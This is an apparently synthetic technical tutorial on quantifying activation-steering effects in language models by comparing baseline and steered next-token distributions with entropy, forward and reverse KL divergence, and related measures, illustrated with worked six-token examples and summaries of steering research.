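# Measuring Steering Effects by Comparing Next-Token Distributions: Entropy, KL Divergence, Jensen-Shannon Divergence, Top-k Overlap and Logit Cosine

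## The two distributions being compared

Steering changes what a language model writes by altering its activations, the vectors it computes between input and output. The model's weights and the prompt stay the same. Usually, a researcher adds one fixed vector to the activations at one layer while the model runs. Researchers have used such vectors to shift a text's sentiment, make it less toxic and change its topic, though the effect varies considerably between prompts.

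Researchers can judge the effect of steering by scoring the generated text or by comparing the probabilities the model computes before producing each token (a word or piece of a word). At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Computing these probabilities after the same text, without and with the added vector, gives a baseline distribution, p, and a steered distribution, q. Five measures summarize the pair as numbers that can be plotted: entropy (how spread out each distribution is), Kullback-Leibler or KL divergence (the average log-ratio between the two), Jensen-Shannon divergence (how far each lies from their average), top-k overlap (how many of the k most likely tokens they share) and logit cosine (the cosine of the angle between the vectors of raw scores behind them).

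### Logits and the softmax

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of tens of thousands of entries or more. At each position in a text the final layer outputs one raw score per vocabulary entry. These scores are the logits, written z₁, z₂ and so on. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

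For example, suppose a model has a vocabulary of only six tokens, and after some text its logits are roughly (1.59, 1.46, 0.61, −0.15, −1.41, −2.10). The softmax then gives p = (0.40, 0.35, 0.15, 0.07, 0.02, 0.01).

Adding the same constant c to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the softmax by exp(c). The zero point of the logits is therefore arbitrary, and they are commonly centred by subtracting their mean over the vocabulary. The six logits above are already centred.

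Multiplying every logit by a positive number a does change the probabilities. The ratio of any two probabilities depends only on the gap between their logits:

pᵢ / pⱼ = exp(zᵢ − zⱼ)

Multiplying the logits by a positive number a changes the ratio pᵢ / pⱼ to (pᵢ / pⱼ)ᵃ. A ratio above 1 stays above 1, so the tokens keep the same order. If a is larger than 1, the distribution becomes more concentrated on the most likely tokens, and if a is smaller than 1, it becomes flatter. The temperature setting in text generation does the same thing, with a equal to one over the temperature.

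Because of the exponential, equal changes in logits also have very unequal effects on probabilities. Adding 2 to the logit of the first token in the example raises its probability from 0.40 to about 0.83, while adding 2 to the last token's logit raises its probability from 0.01 to about 0.07.

### Adding a vector and running the model twice

Inside a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each token position carries a vector that the layers update one after another by adding their outputs to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. It has 1,600 numbers per position in GPT-2-XL and 4,096 in Llama 2-7B-Chat. A steering vector v is another list of the same length, and steering replaces the activation h at a chosen layer with

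h′ = h + αv

where α is the steering strength. The later layers then carry on from h′ as if nothing had happened.

Researchers compute v in several ways. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, ran the model on two contrasting prompts such as "Love" and "Hate", recorded the activations entering one layer, and subtracted one set from the other. A later method, contrastive activation addition, averages such differences over many pairs. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used 250 multiple-choice questions per vector, each with one answer that matched the intended behaviour and one that did not. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, took directions from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break activations into a large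 set of mostly inactive features.

The arithmetic is the same in each case, but the papers scale α differently, so its values can't be compared directly between them. Turner and colleagues multiplied the raw difference by a coefficient that was typically below 15. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, set the size of the added vector as a fraction of the length of h.

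Vectors of equal length can change the output by different amounts, so the size of an intervention has to be measured at the output. Turner and colleagues added random vectors to GPT-2-XL, scaled to match the length of an "Anger" minus "Calm" vector, and compared the two kinds of vector on dozens of prompts. The random vectors changed the next-token distribution more than the anger vector did, although the generated text looked much the same as without them.

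The reading itself takes two forward passes:

1. Run the unmodified model on a text and save the logits at the position of interest.
2. Run the same model on the same tokens, adding αv at the chosen layer, and save the logits at the same position.
3. Apply the softmax to both sets of logits to obtain p and q.

The weights, the text and all the computation below the chosen layer are identical in the two runs, so any difference between p and q comes from the added vector. At α = 0, p and q should be equal up to rounding error, which is a useful check on the code.

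p and q must be computed on the same text. If each version of the model wrote its own continuation, the two texts would soon differ, and from then on p and q would differ partly because of the text. Teacher forcing, which feeds both versions a fixed text, avoids this problem. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) compares full-vocabulary distributions token by token on text that the unsteered model generated, but notes that this comparison does not capture all the ways steering changes which texts the model produces.

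A large change in the logit vector can leave the next-token distribution almost unchanged, so measuring only the logits, before the softmax, can mislead. For the features that Duan screened in Gemma-2-2B, the change in the logit vector had a length of about 34, but the KL divergence between the clean and steered distributions averaged about 0.001. Gemma 2's vocabulary has about 256,000 entries, so a length of 34 corresponds to a typical change of less than 0.07 per logit. Any change common to all tokens also adds to the length, but the softmax discards it.

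### How much changed, and whether the change was wanted

People steer for a purpose, and a target measure scores that purpose directly. The standard one is the logit difference between a wanted token r and an unwanted token s:

LD(r, s) = z_r − z_s = ln(p_r / p_s)

The steering effect is the logit difference in the steered run minus the logit difference in the baseline run. The arbitrary zero point of the logits cancels within each logit difference, as does anything that raises both tokens' logits equally, such as a general shift towards answering the question at all.

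Multiple-choice questions suit this measure well. In one of Braun's test sets, the model chooses between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars after a week, with the two options labelled by letter. The target behaviour is a preference for immediate reward, so r is the letter for the 10 dollars and s is the letter for the 100 dollars. Open-ended aims such as "more polite" have no obvious pair of tokens, so the choice of r and s is a judgement and should be reported with the result. Braun also stresses that effect sizes differ across samples and that steering can have the opposite of the intended effect on some of them, so the score for each prompt is worth keeping as well as the average.

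A logit difference can improve merely because steering has made the model less certain about everything. Suppose the baseline model favours the unwanted answer with LD = −4, and steering only halves every logit. The difference rises to −2, an apparent effect of +2. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that damage pushing a model towards a uniform distribution can look like an improvement, and they advise checking the two tokens separately.

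A divergence between p and q depends on the probability of every token, so it would reflect the flattening, but it does not distinguish wanted from unwanted change. Relabeling the tokens in the same way in both distributions leaves the divergence unchanged, because the formula does not mark any token as the goal. Moving a fifth of the probability onto the right answer therefore gives the same divergence as moving it onto a nonsense token that started out equally unlikely.

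*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) tests whether a KL divergence below 12 predicts that steering produced its intended answer. All 7 cases scored as successes fell below the threshold, but so did 12 scored as failures, at least 3 of which were correct outputs that the scoring had missed. With so few successes, the threshold can only be rough. Still, a very large divergence ruled out success in this sample, but a modest one was only weak evidence that steering had produced the intended answer.

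A stronger effect on the target behaviour need not come with a larger shift in the model's distributions. In *Minimally Invasive Steering*, the method that achieved the highest reward (the target measure there) also shifted the distributions less than unregularized steering did. Sadeghi and Becker score the intended behaviour on one set of texts and measure the side effect as the average KL divergence on neutral sentences. Divergence on neutral text is easier to interpret than divergence in general, because steering is meant to change nothing there. They caution that two interventions with equal side effects on neutral sentences may still disrupt a particular task to different degrees.

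### Where the comparison comes from

In 2023, Turner and colleagues compared steered and unsteered probabilities, but only for the token that actually came next in the text. They built a vector from the word "weddings" minus a blank space, added it at layer 16 of GPT-2-XL with a coefficient of 1, and ran both versions of the model over 500 documents from a web-text corpus. They recorded the log-probability each version assigned to each of about 500,000 tokens, then averaged the differences by token, dropping tokens that occurred 20 times or fewer.

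Most of the tokens with the largest increases were wedding words. The log-probability of "bride" rose by 1.62 on average, which multiplies its probability by about five, and that of "wedding" rose by 1.03. Two odd tokens, "OG" and "08", were also near the top. The largest decreases were smaller (−0.37 for "Image"), and those tokens had no common theme.

A related test measured perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts a text, separately on wedding-related and unrelated sentences. Steering multiplied perplexity by 0.875 on the wedding-related sentences and by 0.994 on the others. Putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence, with no steering, multiplied it by 0.890 and 1.132. The two methods improved predictions by similar amounts on wedding-related sentences, but the added word made predictions worse on unrelated ones, where steering had almost no effect.

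This analysis uses only the probability that each distribution gives to the token in the document. If steering changes the probabilities of other tokens but not that one, the log-probability stays the same. Measures that compare the whole distributions capture these changes. Much of the work on how to choose an output measure comes from a related technique, activation patching, in which a researcher replaces an activation with one saved from a run on a different prompt to find out which parts of a model matter for an answer. For example, a researcher might run the model on "The Colosseum is in", insert an activation from "The Eiffel Tower is in", and measure how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris".

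Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, showed that the conclusion can depend on how one scores that movement. In GPT-2 XL, they compared patching at the last token of the subject's name with patching at the middle tokens. When they corrupted prompts by swapping in a similar subject, patching the last token had 4.33 times the effect of patching the middle tokens if scored by the probability of the right answer, but 1.22 times if scored by logit difference. When they corrupted prompts with random noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the two measures disagreed about which position mattered more.

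They traced another discrepancy to the correct name's low probability after corruption. GPT-2 small contains two attention heads (components that move information between positions) that make the correct name less likely in a sentence-completion task. After corruption, the name's average probability was only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Patching one of the two heads lowered it by 0.022, just short of the cut-off for detection, so scoring by probability missed that head. Logit difference and KL divergence both detected it.

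Both papers favour the logit difference for comparing a specific pair of answers, and both give KL divergence a more limited role. Zhang and Nanda call KL divergence a reasonable choice that tracks the full output. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend it for comparing whole outputs, but note that it also picks up variation the researcher may not care about. They also suggest routinely computing several measures, since each takes little compute compared with running the model. Patching and steering differ in purpose, and a patched activation comes from a real run, whereas a steered one may resemble nothing the model normally produces. The argument about measures still applies to steering because it concerns what one can learn from a pair of output distributions.

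### Three edits to a six-token distribution

The six-token distribution above can serve as a baseline for three artificial "steering effects". Edit A doubles every logit, which squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. Edit B swaps the probabilities of the two leading tokens. Edit C raises the last token's probability from 0.01 to 0.21 and multiplies each of the other five by 0.79/0.99.

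| Token | Centred logit | Baseline p | Edit A | Edit B | Edit C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.59 | 0.40 | 0.5155 | 0.35 | 0.3192 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 0.35 | 0.3947 | 0.40 | 0.2793 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.0725 | 0.15 | 0.1197 |
| 4 | −0.15 | 0.07 | 0.0158 | 0.07 | 0.0559 |
| 5 | −1.41 | 0.02 | 0.0013 | 0.02 | 0.0160 |
| 6 | −2.10 | 0.01 | 0.0003 | 0.01 | 0.2100 |

The columns for A and C don't sum to exactly 1 because of rounding. Real steering usually mixes all three kinds of change across a far larger vocabulary, but they are easier to follow separately.

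Edit A makes the model more certain without changing the order of its candidates. Edit B swaps the order of tokens 1 and 2, whose logits start only 0.13 apart. The change in logits is very small, but a model that always picks its most probable token would write a different word. Edit C amounts to adding about 3.27 to the logit of token 6 and leaving the other logits unchanged. This moves token 6 from last place to third, while token 1 stays first.

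Whether any of these counts as successful steering depends on the target. If the goal is to get token 2 instead of token 1, B succeeds, C has no effect on the logit difference, and A doubles the existing preference for token 1. If the goal is to get token 6 instead of token 1, C helps a lot, B helps slightly, and A makes things worse.

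## Entropy and how concentrated the prediction is

Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. For a next-token distribution p, it is

H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The surprise of token i is −ln pᵢ. It is zero for a token that was certain and large for one that was very unlikely. Entropy is the average surprise, with each token weighted by its probability. Natural logarithms give entropy in nats and base-2 logarithms give it in bits, where one bit is about 0.693 nats.

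For the six-token baseline, the terms are 0.367, 0.367, 0.285, 0.186, 0.078 and 0.046, which add up to 1.329 nats. Entropy has a minimum of zero, when one token has all the probability, and a maximum of ln V, when all V tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely. The maximum is 1.79 nats for six tokens and about 12.5 nats for Gemma 2's 256,000.

The exponential of entropy, exp(H), is easier to picture because it is an effective number of candidate tokens. If N tokens are equally likely and the rest are impossible, exp(H) is N. The baseline's exp(H) is 3.78, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among slightly fewer than four equally likely tokens.

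This number can mislead when a distribution has a long tail. Suppose a model puts 0.90 on one token and spreads the other 0.10 evenly over 10,000 tokens. The entropy is 1.25 nats and the effective number is about 3.5, close to the baseline's, even though the baseline's top token has a probability of only 0.40. Reporting the top token's probability next to the entropy helps show this difference.

### Entropy changes in the three edits

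The entropy change is H(q) − H(p), the steered value minus the baseline value.

| | Entropy (nats) | Change | Effective candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.329 | – | 3.78 |
| Edit A (sharpen) | 0.975 | −0.354 | 2.65 |
| Edit B (swap the top two) | 1.329 | 0 | 3.78 |
| Edit C (promote token 6) | 1.530 | +0.201 | 4.62 |

Edit B changes the most likely token but leaves the entropy unchanged. The formula adds up one term per probability, regardless of which token each probability belongs to, so reordering the probabilities cannot affect the result. This would hold even if the whole baseline were reversed, so that the token at 0.01 moved to 0.40. *A Measure of Predictive Sharpness for Probabilistic Models* (2025) relies on this property in its proofs, where it sorts the probabilities before analysing their entropy.

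Entropy describes one distribution at a time, so it is not a distance between two distributions. If p and q have different entropies, they must be different distributions, but they can also differ when their entropies are equal.

The sign of the entropy change is more informative than its size. A and C both change the entropy by a few tenths of a nat, but A makes the prediction more concentrated and C makes it less so, which the absolute change would not show.

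Averaging signed changes can hide steering effects, because sharpening on some prompts cancels flattening on others. If steering acted like edit A on half the prompts and like edit C on the other half, the mean signed change would be −0.076 nats, while the mean absolute change would be 0.277 nats. Reporting both means, or plotting the signed change for every position, shows whether a small signed mean comes from small effects or from large opposing ones.

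### How probabilities move as steering gets stronger

Entropy may not rise or fall steadily as steering strength increases. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) explain why in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, using a simplified language model. Each concept is a separate set of tokens, and each context contains tokens from only one concept. A token is more likely after a context from its own concept than after a context from another concept. The model stores one vector per context and turns it into logits with a single linear map, and its predictions match the training probabilities exactly. The steering vector is the average vector for contexts with the target concept minus the average for contexts without it.

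Under these assumptions, steering with strength α gives

qᵢ = pᵢ exp(αMᵢ) / Σⱼ pⱼ exp(αMⱼ)

Here Mᵢ, which they call the log-odds of token i, is the token's average log-probability in contexts with the concept minus its average in contexts without the concept. Tokens of the target concept have positive M, and all other tokens have zero or negative M.

The rate at which a token's probability changes is

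dqᵢ/dα = qᵢ (Mᵢ − M̄)

where M̄ is the average of M under the steered distribution. A token gains probability while its M is above this average and loses it once the average is higher. The average itself keeps rising with α, because probability keeps moving towards tokens with high M. Most tokens therefore rise to a single peak and then decline. The exceptions are the tokens with the highest M, which only rise, and those with the lowest, which only fall.

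We can illustrate this by giving the tokens in the six-token example invented values of M. Tokens 5 and 6 belong to the target concept and have M = 1 and M = 2. Token 1 belongs to an opposite concept and has M = −1. Tokens 2, 3 and 4 are unrelated and have M = 0.

| α | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 | Token 6 | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.350 | 0.150 | 0.070 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 1.33 |
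| 1 | 0.174 | 0.414 | 0.177 | 0.083 | 0.064 | 0.087 | 1.57 |
| 2 | 0.041 | 0.266 | 0.114 | 0.053 | 0.112 | 0.414 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.070 | 0.030 | 0.014 | 0.080 | 0.803 | 0.75 |
| 4 | <0.001 | 0.011 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.035 | 0.947 | 0.26 |

Token 2 is unrelated to the target, but its probability rises at first because token 1 is losing probability quickly and the remaining tokens share it. At α = 0 the average M is −0.36, so an M of zero is above average. Token 2's probability peaks near α = 0.9, then falls as tokens 5 and 6 become more likely. Token 5 peaks near α = 2.1, while token 6 keeps rising. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that off-target tokens always peak at a lower α than target tokens. Some off-target tokens peak at a negative α, so their probability only falls under positive steering.

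As α increases in this example, the entropy rises from its baseline of 1.33, then falls well below it. It crosses the baseline near α = 2.27, where the probability of token 6 has risen from 0.01 to about 0.54. Measuring only the entropy at that strength would show no effect.

As α increases from 0, entropy initially rises if the vector favours tokens that were unlikely under the baseline, and falls if it favours tokens that were already likely. This follows from the formula for q, which gives the slope of the entropy at α = 0 as minus the covariance of M and ln p under the baseline.

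At very high strengths, the simplified model puts all its probability on the tokens with the highest M. If several tie, they share it in proportion to their baseline probabilities. But real transformers rescale the activations just before computing the logits, which keeps the logits from growing without limit. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that if the vector is added at every position, the logits approach fixed values as the strength grows, and these values depend on the steering vector but not the prompt. The entropy then settles at a fixed value, which may be low but need not be zero.

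They tested the predictions on 11 models, from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion. The others were three sizes of GPT-2, two of Gemma 3, two smaller Qwen 3 models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. The 12 concepts were apathetic, depression, evil, humorous, impolite, joy, lying, optimistic, math, coding, medical and sycophancy. For each experiment they plotted the eight tokens that were most likely at α = 200. Most of these rose and then fell in probability, while a few kept rising and came to dominate. With steering at middle or late layers, the dominant tokens usually fitted the concept, such as "happiness" and "laughter" for joy. They fitted less often when steering was at early layers.

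These plots support the predicted shape better than the details. The researchers chose the tokens because they were likely under very strong steering, so the plots give less evidence about the thousands of tokens that never became likely. Under the simplified model, the dominant tokens should also have the most extreme log-odds. They did at the final layer, but generally not at intermediate layers.

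### Steering one layer or all of them

Lower entropy can be useful when a model samples its output. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, trained steering vectors with reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for correct answers to mathematics problems. They trained either vectors at all layers together or one vector at a single layer. They tested the vectors on six mathematics benchmarks using both sampling, which draws each token at random according to its probability, and greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token.

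Mean accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in per cent, was as follows.

| | Sampled | Greedy |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 14.3 | 24.8 |
| Vector at layer 15 only | 39.2 | 43.9 |
| Vectors at all layers | 42.9 | 42.6 |

With sampling, no single-layer vector matched the all-layer vectors, and the best, at layer 16, reached 40.1. With greedy decoding, several did. Sinii and colleagues suggest that a single-layer vector targets the right mechanisms but cannot reduce the entropy of the next-token distribution enough. The best token often has the highest probability, but sampling still picks worse tokens too often.

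The evidence for this is indirect, since it comes from accuracy under two decoding methods. Accuracy when sampling depends on how much probability goes to tokens other than the top one and on how harmful those tokens are. A model that splits probability between two equally good words has higher entropy but is no less accurate for it. Layer 15 was also the best of 28 layers under greedy decoding, so its small lead over the all-layer vectors may be partly luck. The gap between the two decoding methods is less likely to be luck, because 26 of the 28 single-layer vectors scored higher with greedy decoding. Computing the entropy of both kinds of steered model on the same fixed solutions would test the explanation directly.

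### What a fall in entropy can mean

A fall in entropy can also accompany worse output. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) studies a method that intervenes on only some of the tokens during generation. Moderate intervention lowered the entropy. As the strength rose from 0.5 to 4.0, entropy kept falling, but performance often levelled off or got worse. The paper suggests that the distribution had probably become sharper without becoming more correct, as with edit A. Intervening on too many tokens or too strongly eventually made the entropy rise again.

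A low entropy can have several causes, which call for different checks. One is that the model may be more confident in its answer. A researcher can test whether that confidence is justified by measuring the probability of the right answer on each of a set of questions with known answers. If the model becomes equally certain about the questions it gets wrong, steering has only made it overconfident. Entropy can't distinguish these cases, so it is more useful alongside other measures. *Mechanistic Indicators of Steering Effectiveness in Large Language Models* (Jafari, 2026) uses an entropy-derived measure together with KL divergence to predict steering quality.

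Repetition also lowers entropy. Once a model starts repeating a phrase, the next word is easy to predict, so entropy falls over the text it generates, though it may stay normal on a fixed text the model didn't write. Comparing entropy on the two texts, counting repeated phrases and checking output length can reveal repetition. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one method for making responses more compassionate increased their length from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at high strengths, while two other methods kept the length at or below the baseline. Such a large increase doesn't prove repetition, but it is a reason to read the outputs.

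Some papers also report an entropy score for the generated text, which is a different quantity from the entropy of a next-token distribution. *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (2025) tests two ways of improving a steering vector. Removing noisy features lowered the text's entropy score from 7.13 to 7.02, which the paper interprets as a loss of diversity and fluency, but raised the steering success rate from 45.6% to 49.2%. Adding relevant features raised the entropy score to 7.24 and the success rate to 52.8%. Success improved in both cases, so the direction of the entropy change did not predict it.

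The third cause is collapse at very high steering strengths, when the same few tokens dominate regardless of the prompt. One way to detect it is to average the steered distributions over many unrelated prompts and compute the entropy of that average. A confident model favours different tokens after different prompts, so the average stays spread out even if each distribution is sharp. In a collapse, the average is almost as concentrated as the individual distributions.

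Cross-entropy gives further evidence of damage. It is the average negative log-probability a model assigns to the tokens of an actual text, and its exponential is the perplexity. Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured it for steered models on a million tokens of ordinary web text. It rose as α moved away from 0 in either direction, at first roughly with the square of α, and levelled off at high strengths, as expected once the predictions stop depending on the prompt. They propose first ruling out strengths at which the distribution collapses, then choosing the strength at which the model expresses the concept most while the rise in cross-entropy stays below a set limit.

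*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation* uses cross-entropy to measure how poorly the unsteered model predicts the steered model's text when given a system prompt asking for the desired behaviour. It applies the same measure to the unsteered model's own response for comparison. Cross-entropy was lowest near the best steering strength for most combinations of method and behaviour tested. Repetitive text can also have low cross-entropy because it is easy to predict, so low-scoring text needs to be checked for repeated phrases.

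## KL divergence, its direction and the tail

KL divergence compares two distributions token by token, so it detects changes of order that leave entropy the same. It has two directions. Forward KL averages the log-ratio of p to q under the baseline distribution, and reverse KL averages the log-ratio of q to p under the steered distribution:

KL(p||q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

KL(q||p) = Σᵢ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

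Forward KL is the cross-entropy of q on tokens drawn from p, minus the entropy of p. It therefore measures the average extra surprisal when the steered model, rather than the baseline model, predicts tokens sampled from the baseline model. Reverse KL swaps the roles of the two models.

Both are zero if p and q are identical and positive otherwise. This is because ln x is never more than x − 1, so Σᵢ pᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) is at most Σᵢ (qᵢ − pᵢ), which is zero because both distributions add up to 1. Individual terms in a KL sum can still be negative.

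Steering can also lower the surprise at a single token. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) shows that the change in surprise at an observed token equals the forward KL plus a term that averages to zero if the token is sampled from the baseline. Averaging the change over text sampled from the baseline model therefore estimates forward KL. The average over human-written text is not an estimate of forward KL and can be negative if steering improves the predictions.

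### The sum for the three edits

For the three edits, the two directions give these values in nats.

| | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Edit A (sharpen) | 0.159 | 0.097 |
| Edit B (swap the top two) | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| Edit C (promote token 6) | 0.193 | 0.461 |

Edit B has the smallest divergence by far, although it is the only edit that changes the most likely token. It swaps the probabilities of two tokens that were nearly equally likely, so their log-ratios are just ±0.134. The term for token 1 is 0.40 × 0.134 = 0.053 and the term for token 2 is −0.35 × 0.134 = −0.047, which sum to a divergence of 0.0067 before rounding. Reversing the direction exchanges the roles of the two tokens, so the result is the same.

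Forward KL puts A and C close together, while reverse KL separates them by a factor of nearly five. The separate terms show why.

| Token | A, forward | A, reverse | C, forward | C, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.101 | 0.131 | 0.090 | −0.072 |
| 2 | −0.042 | 0.047 | 0.079 | −0.063 |
| 3 | 0.109 | −0.053 | 0.034 | −0.027 |
| 4 | 0.104 | −0.024 | 0.016 | −0.013 |
| 5 | 0.055 | −0.004 | 0.005 | −0.004 |
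| 6 | 0.034 | −0.001 | −0.030 | 0.639 |

Edit A lowers the probability of tokens 3 to 6, which together had a quarter of the baseline probability. Forward KL weights these losses by the tokens' baseline probabilities, and they add 0.303 to the total. Reverse KL weights them by the much smaller steered probabilities, and most of its positive total comes from the gains of tokens 1 and 2.

The main change in edit C is to token 6, whose probability rises from 0.01 to 0.21, a factor of 21. Reverse KL multiplies the logarithm of 21, which is 3.04, by the steered probability of 0.21 and adds the result. Forward KL multiplies it by the baseline probability of 0.01 and subtracts the result, so the positive terms in the forward value of 0.193 all come from the probability the other five tokens lost.

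Pinsker's inequality helps in judging how large such values are. A KL of D nats limits the change in any single probability to √(D/2), as *TMPO* (2026) notes in work on training diffusion models. For edit B the limit is 0.058, and the actual change is 0.05. The limit holds for either direction of KL, so the smaller of the two KL values gives the tighter limit. However, a tiny change in probability can produce a large KL if the ratio between the old and new probabilities is extreme enough.

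### Rare tokens

Forward KL is large if steering removes probability from tokens that the baseline favoured. Suppose the probability of token 1 fell from 0.40 to one in a million, and the other tokens gained the lost probability in proportion to their baseline probabilities. Forward KL would be 4.85 nats and reverse KL would be 0.51. Reverse KL could not rise above 0.51 however far token 1 fell, because a token with almost no steered probability contributes almost nothing to it.

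Reverse KL is large if steering promotes tokens that were very unlikely under the baseline. If steering raises a token's probability from one in a million to 0.20 and reduces all the others in proportion, forward KL is 0.22 nats and reverse KL is 2.26. If the token had started at one in a billion, forward KL would still be 0.22, but reverse KL would be 3.64.

This means each direction is nearly blind to one kind of change in the tail, the many tokens with low probability:

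- Forward KL hardly depends on how unlikely a promoted token was. It reflects the probability taken from the other tokens, whether this went to a plausible synonym or to a fragment of computer code.
- Reverse KL hardly depends on how thoroughly steering suppresses an unlikely token. If a token falls from 0.01 to one in a million, reverse KL is 0.010 and forward KL is 0.082. Each further thousandfold drop adds 0.069 to forward KL and practically nothing to reverse KL.

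Both directions of KL can stay small even when a token in the tail becomes much more likely. If a token's probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, the forward KL is 0.001 and the reverse KL is 0.006, but the model samples that token about a thousand times as often. If such a token matters, for example because it starts a harmful answer, its probability has to be measured separately.

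Much of the writing on the two directions comes from distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's next-token probabilities. Forward KL penalises the student for giving low probability to any token that is likely under the teacher, which *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) calls mode-covering behaviour. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) says that forward KL encourages the student to spread probability over many tokens, including the tail. Reverse KL is mode-seeking. The student can concentrate on one of the teacher's likely options and drop the rest, but it must avoid tokens that have almost no probability under the teacher. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) argues that this tends to give the student a lower entropy than the teacher, at least until the gap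 between the two grows too large.

These labels describe what happens when someone trains a model to make the divergence small. Measuring a fixed steering vector doesn't minimise anything, so the vector has no such tendency. The labels do matter for methods that search for a vector using KL as a penalty. A reverse KL penalty penalises a vector lightly for dropping alternatives and heavily for introducing tokens the baseline would almost never write.

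The names can also cause confusion. *TMPO* writes its forward KL as KL(q||p) because its q is the target and its p is the model being trained. In the steering literature, *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* puts the steered distribution first, while Xu puts the baseline first. For edit C, the order alone changes the result by a factor of 2.4, so a KL value should be reported with its formula.

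### Small changes and the square of steering strength

For small changes, both directions give nearly the same number, and it has a simple form. Let δᵢ be the change that steering makes to the logit of token i. The softmax then gives

qᵢ = pᵢ exp(δᵢ) / Σⱼ pⱼ exp(δⱼ)

Write dᵢ for δᵢ minus its average under the baseline distribution. Subtracting a constant from every logit change doesn't alter q. Putting q into the forward formula gives, exactly,

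KL(p||q) = ln Σᵢ pᵢ exp(dᵢ)

because the average of d under p is zero. If every dᵢ is small, exp(dᵢ) is close to 1 + dᵢ + dᵢ²/2. The middle term averages to zero, and the logarithm of 1 plus a small number is close to that number, so

KL(p||q) ≈ ½ Σᵢ pᵢ dᵢ²

The sum is the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its baseline probability. KL is therefore about half this variance. The same result holds for reverse KL, and *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* derives it in that direction.

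The square also has a geometric explanation. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) uses the fact that KL between softmax distributions is a Bregman divergence, the gap between a convex function and one of its tangents. The function is the logarithm of the softmax's denominator. Forward KL is the gap at the steered logits when the tangent touches the curve at the baseline logits, and reverse KL swaps the two points. Near the point of contact, the gap grows with the square of the distance from that point, at a rate set by the curvature.

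Xu rewrites the variance as a sum over pairs of tokens. Each pair contributes the squared change in the gap between its two logits, multiplied by both tokens' baseline probabilities. If a model gives "cup" and "glass" a probability of 1/2 each, raising one logit by ε and lowering the other by ε produces a KL of about ε²/2. The same change to two improbable tokens produces a KL close to zero, although the two changes would have the same score under a measure that weights all pairs equally.

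This helps to explain why large logit changes had tiny effects in Duan's experiments. A KL of 0.001 corresponds to a probability-weighted standard deviation of only about 0.045 in the logit changes.

If the logit changes are proportional to the steering strength α, their variance is proportional to α². Doubling a small α therefore roughly quadruples KL. For a vector added just before the final linear map to the logits, the proportionality is exact. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, extend the result to earlier layers. If J is the matrix that describes how a small change at the chosen layer alters the final activation, then adding αv gives

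KL(p||q) ≈ ½ α² vᵀGv, with G = JᵀHJ

where H describes how changes in the final activation affect the probabilities. The factor vᵀGv depends on the direction of v, which is why vectors of equal length can have different effects.

The approximation fails in several ways. Its accuracy for the three edits varies widely.

| | Half the variance | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit A | 0.254 | 0.159 | 0.097 |
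| Edit B | 0.00666 | 0.00668 | 0.00668 |
| Edit C | 0.053 | 0.193 | 0.461 |

The approximation is almost exact for edit B, which changes two logits by 0.13 each. It is too high for edit A, which changes the logits much more. For edit C it is too low, by a factor of 3.6 in the forward direction and 8.7 in the reverse direction. Edit C raises only token 6 relative to the others, by 3.27. The formula weights this change by the token's baseline probability of 0.01, which keeps the variance small even though the edit raises that probability to 0.21.

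*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* notes that, in general, either the true KL or its approximation can be larger. Both are at most half the squared length of the logit change, but this bound is very loose. For the length of 34 in Duan's experiments, the bound is 578 nats.

For vectors added at earlier layers, J also changes as the activation moves, because the later layers are nonlinear. Wang and colleagues therefore make large changes in several steps and recompute G at each one. A simple check for any steering vector is to plot KL/α² against α. The curve stays flat while the approximation holds and bends where it fails.

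### Step-like curves

A KL curve that grows with the square of α looks flat near zero and steep later, so this shape alone is not evidence of a threshold in the model.

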